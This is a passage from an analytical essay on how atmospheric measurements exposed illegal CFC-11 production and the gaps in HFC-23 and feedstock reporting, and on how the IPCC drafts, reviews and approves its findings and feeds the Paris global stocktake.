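Emissions without production are not suspicious in themselves, because old foam and cooling equipment leak CFC-11 for decades. The *bank* of CFC-11 in this foam and equipment was still about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. If nobody refills the bank, it should leak less each year as it empties. The ozone panel's assessments had projected that the decline of CFC-11 in the air would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002. Instead, the rate of decline held steady for ten years and then fell by half. Emissions averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

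The measurements came from 12 remote sites, including the South Pole, Samoa and northern Alaska. Staff at each site fill a pair of flasks about once a week, when the wind brings clean air. A laboratory in Colorado analyses the air on two separate instruments, and some sites also have automatic instruments. All three systems recorded the slowdown, so a faulty detector could not explain it.

A change in the atmosphere might also have slowed the decline in CFC-11. If less air had been reaching the stratosphere, less CFC-11 would have been destroyed there, and the decline would have slowed without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this partly by comparing the hemispheres. Most CFC-11 is emitted in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air always contains slightly more. This difference grew by 50% after 2012. Slower mixing alone could have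 caused that only if the mixing time had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years, but then other industrial gases would have shown the same effect, and they did not.

The other check used air from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives pollution from Asia in autumn. Every autumn from 2009, samples high in HCFC-22, a refrigerant, were also high in dichloromethane, a solvent. Such samples contained extra CFC-11 only after 2012. The team traced the winds backwards and found that the polluted air had come by way of eastern Asia.

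Three-dimensional models using real weather data indicated that shifting winds had caused part of the slowdown, and that the true increase might be as little as half the estimate. But no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference between the hemispheres.

Old foam could account for the CFC-11 only if the share leaking from the bank each year had doubled in about 15 years, with a jump after 2012. Demolition of old buildings might cause such an increase, but it should have started in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and US emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again and not reporting it.

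### Tracing the plumes

Remote stations are good for measuring global totals because no nearby factory disturbs the readings, but their distance from factories also makes it hard to locate a source. Locating one requires a station close enough downwind to detect a plume before it disperses.

Two such stations existed, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used records from both stations in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. The records showed spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. In an account for Dialogue Earth, the researchers describe running computer models that use weather data to simulate a plume's path. These models show how strongly each reading depends on emissions from each patch of land upwind, so the researchers could look for the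 pattern of emissions that best matched the whole series of readings.

Researchers found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, this was about 40 to 60% of the global increase. Stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their own regions.

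The rest of the increase might have come from parts of China whose emissions the two stations cannot detect, or from other countries with no station nearby. Two years later, scientists still did not know where it had come from.

Air samples also could not identify the industry responsible. That evidence came from the Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and the *New York Times*. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that both had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 after the ban.

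### The response, and the fall in emissions

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2013 | Global emissions start to rise |
| November 2017 | *Nature* receives the first paper on the rise |
| May 2018 | *Nature* publishes it |
| November 2018 | The Parties, meeting in Quito, ask their panels for more information |
| Late 2018 and 2019 | China inspects factories and announces stricter enforcement |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace part of the rise to eastern China; a task force of the technology panel reports |
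| During 2019 | Global emissions return to roughly their 2008–2012 level |
| February 2021 | Two papers in *Nature* report the fall |

China had started its inspections before the regional evidence was published. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that the environment ministry rejected the findings when they appeared, but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for companies caught making CFC-11.

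The same measurements that revealed the rise later showed that it had ended. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined data from NOAA and an independent network, AGAGE. By late 2019 and early 2020, the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling by 1.0 ± 0.1% a year, faster than in any earlier year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. In the one-box sum, this puts emissions at about 0.74% of the burden, down from 0.89% in 2002–2012. The full calculation, corrected for shifting winds, put 2019 emissions at 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, down 18,000 ± 6,000 from 2018. The difference between the hemispheres also narrowed, and CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with other pollution from Asia.

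After the correction for winds, the estimated rise between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018 was 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes. This supports the original 2018 estimate, despite the earlier worry that it might be double the true figure.

Montzka and colleagues think the fall probably came from enforcement in China and elsewhere. The timing fits, and the pandemic can't have been the cause because emissions were already down before factories closed in early 2020. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found a large drop in eastern China, which Montzka and colleagues estimate made up 60 ± 30% of the global fall. But inspectors found little production compared with what the air measurements implied. Nobody has published a full account of who made the gas, how much they made or why they stopped. Publicity may have led some producers to stop before an inspector arrived.

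By far the longest delay was the roughly five years between the first rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first paper. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because year-to-year changes in the winds can shift the growth rate of CFC-11 by about 0.2 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 12,000 tonnes of emissions. The weather could therefore have produced the whole signal in any single year, and the scientists had to wait to see whether it persisted. Emissions returned to their earlier level within about 20 months of publication.

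The 2014 assessment came too early to catch the rise. Scientists discovered it through routine sampling, which continues between the reports published every four years. The assessments still helped, because the measured decline looked too slow when compared with their projections. The 2018 assessment also estimated that emissions, if they stayed at their 2002–2016 average, would add about 300 parts per trillion of chlorine to the air by 2100. Montzka and colleagues expected less than 60 if the fall in emissions lasted.

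The scientists caught the problem early. Dhomse and colleagues (2019), in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, calculated that the emissions had probably affected ozone very little up to then. They estimated that the ozone hole would recover about two years late if the producers had put most of the gas into foam and then wound down production over ten years.

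CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the unreported production the Montreal Protocol's first known substantive violation. In a CIRES news release, Montzka said that the treaty appeared to have passed a major test. That seems fair, but emissions in 2019 were still 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would expect with no unreported production, depending on how fast the old bank leaks. The low end is close to nothing, but at the high end a good deal of the problem would have remained.

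### The gap in HFC-23

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22 and one of the most powerful greenhouse gases the treaty covers. Factories can destroy it instead of venting it, and the Kigali Amendment requires countries that have ratified it to do so as far as practicable. A bottom-up estimate therefore depends heavily on how much HFC-23 factories report destroying.

In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*. Under the programmes that China and India had announced to destroy the gas, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Measurements of the air showed that they had risen instead, reaching a record 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018. An error in the lifetime could not explain the gap, because HFC-23 lasts for more than two centuries. Natural removal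 is therefore tiny, and nearly all of the calculated emissions come from the measured increase in the amount of gas in the air. Either factories had destroyed less than the reports implied, or somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it.

The gap was still there in November 2026, when the scientific and technology panels reported on it to the Parties in Kigali, as the Parties had requested in 2023. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Parties responded with a decision in which they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions data derived from measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

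CFC-11 emissions fell within two years of the first paper, but the Parties were still asking for explanations of HFC-23 emissions more than six years after Stanley and colleagues published their paper. One likely reason is that the rules for HFC-23 are looser. By 2010 nobody was supposed to be making CFC-11 for foam, so any large new source was a violation. HFC-23 is a legal by-product of a legal process, and "as far as practicable" leaves room for argument about how much a factory should have destroyed. Another likely reason is that HFC-23 mainly harms the climate, while CFC-11 delays the recovery of the ozone layer, which is easier to raise as a failure of an ozone treaty.

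### Leaks from exempt uses

A country can report everything correctly and still emit far more than the drafters of the Montreal Protocol expected. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as feedstocks. As Reimann and colleagues explain, this exemption was based on the assumptions that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that production for feedstock would decline.

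The assumptions that use of these feedstocks would stay constant and that 0.5% of production would leak both turned out to be wrong. Reimann and colleagues now put typical emissions at 3.6% of production. Reported use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which quotes their study. Someone relying on both assumptions would have underestimated 2024 emissions by a factor of about 19 (7.2 times the leakage and 2.6 times the use).

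Reimann and colleagues project that if leaks continue at 3.6%, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover seven years later (range 6 to 11) than it would with leaks of 0.5%. The 2022 assessment estimated a shorter delay of almost four years, even though it compared current leaks with no leaks. The two calculations also differ in their starting points and projections of future use.

The 0.5% figure went uncorrected for a long time and made the exemption look harmless. A government inspector checking a factory's books would have had no reason to question the figure. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment had already found some feedstock chemicals, including CFCs, escaping in larger amounts than expected. Enforcement cannot stop these leaks because the factories are not breaking the treaty's rules. The Parties would have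 to limit feedstock use or require factories to control their leaks, and the main outcomes of the Kigali meeting include neither.

### Where the measurements run out

Air measurements can only detect gas that has already escaped. Most of the CFC-11 that goes into foam stays there for years, so the illegal producers must have made more than they emitted. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. By the start of 2020, this production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, the stock of CFC-11 that has not yet escaped. That gas will keep leaking even if production stops. Records of production and sales could narrow this estimate, but nobody has provided them.

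The bigger weakness is that monitoring stations don't cover every region. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of the factories. If the factories had been in a region without a nearby station, scientists would still have seen the global rise, but they could have said little about where it came from, and each government could have blamed another. The researchers who traced the CFC-11 wrote in The Conversation (2019) that the case had exposed shortcomings in the networks for detecting regional emissions. They thought more stations would allow scientists to identify future violations faster.

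In a news release from the University of Bristol (2021), Ray Weiss, one of the scientists who run AGAGE, said the Parties were already taking steps to extend measurements to key regions as a direct result of the CFC-11 findings. In November 2026 the Parties were still discussing new stations at talks in Kigali. The talks concerned regions with few or no stations, particularly in the Global South, and covered who would run and pay for the new ones, who could see the data and who would be liable. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Parties accepted the importance of the issue but adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries.

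Money is an obvious obstacle, but there are probably others. A government that hosts a station may be helping to collect evidence against its own factories or a powerful neighbour's, so it has reason to care who controls the data and who answers for a mistaken accusation. At the same meeting, the Parties also failed to agree on proposals that would have strengthened the bottom-up figures by improving licensing, national reporting and measures against illegal trade, and they will return to these in 2027.

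In September 2026 WMO warned that the global network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Losing stations would make it harder to tell whether the ozone layer is recovering as the models predict. It would not necessarily make it harder to catch an illegal CFC producer, because these stations track ozone itself. If a station closes for ten years, the measurements missing from its record cannot be made later.

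## How the IPCC turns published research into agreed findings

The IPCC's authors have to assess many thousands of studies on subjects from ocean currents to carbon taxes, whereas the scientists who traced the new CFC-11 emissions worked with measurements of a single gas. 195 governments then have to agree on a summary of the IPCC's assessment. Separate working groups report on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, and a synthesis report combines their findings. Each cycle takes five to eight years, and the sixth, AR6, finished in 2023.

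### From outline to final draft

Each report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts and officials draft an outline. Under the IPCC (2013) rules of procedure, governments and observer organisations nominate people for this meeting. The Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect to run the work, chooses among them. The governments then decide whether to commission the report, and agree its scope, outline, budget and schedule. (The schedule is usually a formality, but governments have fought over it in the current cycle, AR7.)

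An outline contains only chapter titles and short lists of topics, which leaves the authors a good deal of freedom, but governments still argue about it. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on her observation of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, describes objections to terms such as "fossil fuel", which oil-producing countries wanted to keep out because it drew attention to the main cause of climate change. Governments agreed on the three AR7 outlines in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, according to an IPCC press release.

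Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the Bureau members of each working group select them and can add people whose publications they know. The Bureau members have to balance scientific views, regions and genders, and mix newcomers with experienced authors. The AR6 report on physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries. By the IPCC's count, 41% of the experts it selected came from developing countries or economies in transition, 28% were women, and 63% of the authors had never worked on an IPCC report.

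The authors write the first draft without government involvement. They give priority to peer-reviewed research, but may use reports from governments or companies if they check the quality themselves. They may not cite blogs or broadcasts. They must record valid scientific views that differ from the consensus.

Experts then review the draft. An IPCC (2024) fact sheet explains that reviewers could register for the fifth cycle, AR5, simply by declaring their own expertise. The authors revise the chapters and produce a first draft of the *summary for policymakers*, the short version that most officials and journalists read. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time, and each government sends a single set of comments. After another revision, governments comment in writing on the summary alone. The numbers of comments in AR6 were:

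| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Limiting climate change | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis report | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |
| All four | | | | 206,478 |

Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. For the physical science report, that came to about 320 comments per author. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have considered every substantive point. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the final report, so anyone can look up why the authors rejected an objection.

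According to an IPCC infographic, 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments commented on the physical science report, so about three quarters of the member governments sent no comments. The infographic also gives the number of publications assessed as 14,000. Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counts 13,487 different ones. TIB's *AR6 Quantification* gives approximate totals of 1,106 authors and 48,400 references for the whole assessment cycle, including three special reports.

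Serious errors can still get through this review. The 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific basis. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors kept it. After an outside review in 2010, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors, which covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time. New evidence can only be included in a later report, which can take years. The AR6 physical science report covers only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, and no later report has yet replaced it.

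The workload is also growing. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), the climate literature grew by more than 500% between the fourth and sixth cycles, while the average author team shrank between the fifth and the sixth. Only 18% of the authors surveyed had carried out systematic literature reviews. The rest presumably relied more on existing review papers and on what they and their colleagues already knew.

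### Line-by-line approval

Governments *approve* the summary, which means they discuss and agree on every line. They *accept* the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without going through the text in detail.

| Stage | Who decides | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Governments | Scope, chapters, budget and schedule |
| Author selection | Bureau members of the working group | Who writes each chapter |
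| First and second drafts | Authors, after comments | Anything within the agreed outline |
| Final draft | Authors, after governments comment on the summary | Chapters and summary |
| Approval session | Governments, in discussion with the authors | Any sentence or figure in the summary |
| After approval | Authors | Chapters, to match the summary or make minor edits |

An approval session usually lasts a week, or two when delegates meet online. The authors sit on a podium while delegates work through the text on a screen. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they may go to the back of the room with some of the authors and look for better wording. For a larger dispute, the chair sets up a separate meeting led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The full session then considers whatever they propose, and a sentence passes when nobody asks to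 speak.

The rules require the summary to agree with the chapters, so authors can refuse wording that their evidence does not support. De Pryck writes that in practice governments cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But authors cannot make governments keep a statement. If no wording satisfies everyone, the session can record the disagreement in a footnote or in its minutes, or delete the passage. The philosopher John Broome, an author in AR5, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

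Once governments have approved the summary, the authors edit the chapters to make them consistent with it. These changes are often small. One edit listed in IPCC (2021) replaces "obscure or intensify" with "mask or enhance" in a figure title. Still, readers may find it odd that a summary can alter the text it summarises, and critics of climate science have used the practice to suggest that politicians rewrite the evidence.

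### Words for uncertainty

People can mean different things by words such as "likely" and "almost certain", so the IPCC uses *calibrated language*, a fixed set of terms with stated meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version used in both AR5 and AR6.

Authors first judge the evidence for a finding and how far experts agree about it. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement can be low, medium or high. Five studies that all point the same way might provide limited evidence with high agreement. The combination affects what the authors may say next:

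| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | Authors' judgement | Authors' judgement | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| Low agreement | Describe evidence and agreement only | Authors' judgement | Confidence or probability, if possible |

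*Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high, and generally rises towards the top right of the grid. No formula converts a square into a level, so two careful teams could choose different ones. Confidence is also not a probability. When authors can estimate a probability, from statistics, models or expert judgement, they use the *likelihood* scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
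| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A chain of likely steps may not itself be likely. If each of two independent steps has a 70% chance, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is "about as likely as not". For this reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest judging a cause and its effect separately when a finding depends on both.

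The difference between confidence and likelihood can matter a great deal to a reader. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, a comparison of reports for the website Carbon Brief, gives the example of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water towards Europe. The 2013 report called their collapse this century "very unlikely", meaning a chance of at most 10%. After eight more years of research, the 2021 report expressed less certainty. It gave only "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100, and did not include a probability.

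Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Their warning that authors may stay too close to the figures in the previous report applies especially to periodic assessments.

Readers can misunderstand the terms even when their definitions are fixed. David Budescu and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and interpreted them more accurately when a number appeared beside the word. O'Reilly writes in *Uncertainty* that some kinds of research, such as small anthropological studies, are hard to fit to the scales. IPCC authors may then leave such research out of the key findings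 even when it could help people adapt.

### Human causes of warming, 1990 to 2021

The IPCC has asked in every cycle whether people are warming the planet. McSweeney sets out the answers from all six summaries on physical science:

| Report | Key words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Humankind "is capable of raising" the average surface temperature | None given |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
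| 2001 | Most of the warming of the last 50 years "is likely to have been due to" greenhouse gases | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is "very likely due to" greenhouse gases | over 90% |
| 2013 | It is "extremely likely" that human influence "has been the dominant cause" | 95–100% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Statement of fact |

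In 1990 scientists understood how greenhouse gases trap heat, but they could not yet show that these gases had caused the warming observed by then, which was about the size of natural variations in climate. The 1990 report predicted that detecting the effect unmistakably in observations would take at least another ten years.

Scientists call this problem *attribution*. They calculate how the climate should respond to each possible cause and compare the results with what has happened. According to an IPCC (2007) summary, the observed changes must fit the proposed cause and not fit other plausible explanations. For example, greenhouse gases should warm the surface and cool the stratosphere, which has in fact cooled, whereas a brighter sun should warm both.

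The test becomes easier with time alone. Suppose, to simplify, that human activity warms the planet by 0.2°C per decade and natural variation is typically 0.2°C. After one decade the human effect is as large as the natural variation, and after three decades it is three times as large. The effect becomes steadily easier to see, with no particular day on which it appears.

The 1995 wording came out of a hard negotiation in Madrid, where Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a strong statement and delegates settled on "discernible" instead of "appreciable". Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, then revised it to reflect comments and match the summary. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting its review process. Santer and the IPCC's leaders replied that the procedures required such changes and that the chapter's conclusion had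 not changed. The dispute probably somewhat damaged the IPCC's credibility, but later evidence supported the finding.

By 2001 the IPCC had what it called "new and stronger evidence" and attached a probability to the statement. "Likely" then meant 66–90%, which left a 10–34% chance that the statement was wrong. The 2007 wording reduced this chance to less than 10%, and the 2013 wording to at most 5%. The 2007 summary also called the warming itself "unequivocal" but was less definite about the cause, as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out.

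McSweeney, citing a record of the 2021 session, reports that Luxembourg suggested the stronger word "unequivocal" for the human influence. Several countries supported it, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. The authors confirmed that the sentence was a statement of fact. According to O'Reilly, the compromise was to name the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system", because the evidence for those three was beyond doubt.

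The six statements address slightly different questions. The 2001 and 2007 statements are about whether greenhouse gases had caused *most* of the warming. The 2013 statement covers all human influence, including pollution that cools the planet. The 2021 statement is about whether people have warmed the planet at all, which is easier to be certain about. The same summary also estimated that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming, almost exactly the amount observed. The case did get much stronger, but less neatly than the table suggests.

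The move from "likely" to "very likely", and then to "extremely likely", came from longer temperature records, better models and many separate studies rather than any single discovery. Scientists would have followed this work anyway, but the reporting schedule made them state every few years, in comparable terms, how much their overall judgement had changed.

Repeated assessment also helps to separate changes in the climate from changes in how scientists measure it. The IPCC estimated warming since the late 19th century at 0.78°C in 2013 and 1.09°C in 2021. About 0.19°C of the difference was new warming, and about 0.1°C came from improved data and methods. Comparing only the two totals would overestimate how fast the planet was warming.

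The harm kept growing as the findings became more certain. Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, before the IPCC had detected any human influence on the climate. By the time it called that influence unequivocal, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

### Does consensus understate risk?

A finding that hundreds of authors and every government can accept may be too cautious. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to make predictions less alarming than the evidence justifies. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and fear the damage a false alarm would do to their reputation more than the damage from a missed warning. Their examples include projections of sea-level rise and Arctic ozone loss.

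The best-known case is the 2007 report's treatment of ice sheets. The report projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, which it judged too poorly understood to quantify. The summary stated this. But a planner who built a sea wall for a worst case of 59 cm would have relied on a figure that excluded one of the main dangers. O'Reilly, who also worked on the 2013 paper, notes that a wall designed for the middle of a range is very different from one designed for the top.

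The 2010 guidance (Mastrandrea et al.) responded to this problem by encouraging authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, since risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63–1.01 m for sea-level rise by 2100 with very high emissions, and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites calibrated language as a way for a group to report uncertainty honestly without forcing a consensus.

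Some IPCC projections have also been too high. The 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the rate over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than assumed. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge such overestimates but consider them less common than underestimates. Their evidence is a set of cases rather than a full count of past predictions, so it cannot establish how large the bias is. It is most convincing for processes that scientists understand poorly, where leaving something out can look more rigorous than guessing.

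AI researchers face a similar problem with incomplete estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that a model covering only some of the ways harm could occur may underestimate the total, and that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about catastrophic misuse of AI and some forms of loss of control. The problem closely resembles the missing ice flow. A researcher working alone could make the same mistake, but a panel that reports only what it can quantify would be prone to it. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions, because disagreement between them shows which assumptions matter most.

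### What governments change

Some authors think that governments weaken the reports more than scientific caution does. In 2014 the draft summary of the report on limiting climate change included graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some governments feared that the graphs would affect the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement, and delegates removed them at the session. Governments also disputed the section on international agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol, and cut about three quarters of it, according to Robert Stavins, one of its authors. Some authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. The deleted material stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

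Defenders of approval reply that it gives governments "ownership" of the findings. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science later in negotiations. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing with policymakers. She adds that most government comments make the text clearer and sometimes provide a useful check on abstract statements.

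Approval does not always have this effect. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach, Patrick Freeman and colleagues, compared successive versions of the summaries. It found that government review and approval usually made a summary longer, by 17–53% in recent assessments, but that text shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. This fits the complaints from 2014, but suggests that those disputes were exceptions. Two of the researchers, Mastrandrea and Field, were insiders who had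 written the uncertainty guidance and held senior roles in the IPCC. Length is also a crude measure, since added words can explain a finding or obscure it with qualifications.

Comparing drafts cannot show what authors leave out because they expect governments to object. De Pryck describes authors and Bureau members looking for statements that a government might refuse to accept, which can lead to self-censorship. O'Reilly suspects that authors now use more calibrated terms partly because they expect governments to ask for them. She also describes how Saudi Arabia's delegation used requests for numbers to slow the 2021 session and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify. To measure the full effect of approval, researchers would need to know what the same authors would have written if governments did not have to approve the text.

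The evidence supports a limited version of both arguments. Governments sometimes remove findings that affect their interests, especially those that compare countries or judge policies. They have much less power over findings about the physical climate, where authors can point to strong evidence, and in 2021 some governments pressed for firmer wording. Approval is therefore probably least useful on the questions where governments disagree most.

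A government may also find a report hard to disown even if it has not approved every line. In the Urgenda case, which ended in 2019, Dutch courts ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. They relied partly on a range of cuts that the IPCC's 2007 report gave for developed countries, and the Dutch government did not dispute the underlying climate science. The range came from a chapter, which governments had accepted but not approved line by line.

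## The global stocktake, and the dispute over when its science should arrive

Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own climate target, and nobody else can reject it. The combined targets may therefore fall short of the agreement's aim of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, governments compare their combined efforts with this aim in the global stocktake. Each should then use the result in its next climate pledge, which the agreement calls a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC).

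The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 and relied heavily on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second ends in November 2028, and since January 2024 governments have argued about whether the IPCC should finish the main reports of its seventh assessment in time.

### Collective progress, with no country named

Article 14 requires governments to judge their collective progress in light of equity and "the best available science". They must consider emission cuts, adaptation to climate change, and support for developing countries. The outcome "shall inform" governments when they update their plans "in a nationally determined manner", so they must take it into account, but each decides what to do about it.

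Article 4 requires a new NDC every five years, and each should go further than the one before. A stocktake ends about two years before the next round of NDCs, which gives ministries time to use it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC standoff describes the three phases and gives the dates for the second stocktake:

| Phase | What happens | First stocktake | Second stocktake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Governments, UN bodies and others submit evidence | From November 2021 | From November 2026 |
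| Technical assessment | Experts and delegates discuss the evidence | June 2022 to September 2023 | June 2027 to June 2028 |
| Political consideration | Governments negotiate a decision | Dubai, late 2023 | Ends at the COP33 summit, November 2028 |

(COP stands for conference of the Parties, the yearly UN climate summit.)

When governments wrote the detailed rules in Katowice, Poland, in 2018, they specified that the stocktake's outputs would have "no individual Party focus". Governments can therefore conclude in a stocktake that the world's pledges fall short, but not that India's or Canada's do.

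Limiting the review to collective progress helped make it acceptable, because governments that would have fought over any sentence about themselves could accept a blunt one about the total. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets for named countries, but the United States never joined it and Canada left. Many developing countries also refused to let others judge their plans.

The drawback is that no particular country has to close the gap. Suppose the pledges leave annual emissions 20 billion tonnes too high. India can blame a century of American and European emissions, and the United States can blame recent growth in Asia. The stocktake doesn't specify either country's share. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, each country has a legal limit, so officials knew which government to question once scientists had traced CFC-11 to eastern China.

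The Paris Agreement has a separate process in which experts review each country's own progress reports, but they are not allowed to judge whether that country's target is adequate. Outside groups such as the Climate Action Tracker do that. The Tracker rates governments by name, but no government has to respond to its ratings.

### What the first stocktake found

Two co-facilitators, Harald Winkler of South Africa and Farhan Akhtar of the United States, ran the technical assessment. Delegates and experts met three times, and the written evidence came to more than 170,000 pages. In September 2023 the co-facilitators published 17 key findings on their own responsibility, without the line-by-line government approval that an IPCC summary requires.

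The central finding was that global emissions would have to fall 43% from 2019 levels by 2030, and 60% by 2035, to keep 1.5°C within reach, while the NDCs of the time would have cut them by only about 2% by 2030. The world emitted roughly 59 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2019, in carbon dioxide equivalent. A 43% cut would take about 25 billion tonnes off the yearly total and a 2% cut about 1 billion, leaving a gap of about 24 billion. The co-facilitators, using a slightly different method, put the gap at 20.3–23.9 billion.

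The co-facilitators also found progress. Before the agreement, some projections had pointed to about 4°C of warming by 2100. According to the Dubai decision, the latest NDCs would lower this to 2.1–2.8°C if governments fully carried them out. On adaptation, the co-facilitators found many plans, but most of the action was small and scattered.

These numbers came largely from the IPCC, whose scientists also attended the workshops. Bill Hare, who heads the research and advocacy group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the scientists objected when delegates made arguments the evidence did not support. In his view, this is how delegates to the stocktake came to accept that the pledges were far too weak and that many of the remedies were fairly cheap.

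The political phase was harder because more than 100 countries wanted the Dubai summit to call for a phase-out of fossil fuels, and oil exporters opposed any such wording. Paragraph 28 of the final decision "calls on" governments to contribute to global efforts that include tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Each government decides how to contribute, according to its circumstances. The next paragraph accepts a role for "transitional fuels", which most readers took to mean natural gas.

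Climate Analytics' *Battle lines drawn at IPCC plenary as timeline decision successfully delayed* (2025) calls the Dubai decision the first commitment on fossil fuels from a climate summit. The Glasgow summit of 2021 had already agreed to phase down some coal power, so Dubai was the first to cover fossil fuels as a whole. It took governments almost three decades of summits to name the main cause of climate change in a decision, and that decision doesn't oblige any particular country to act.

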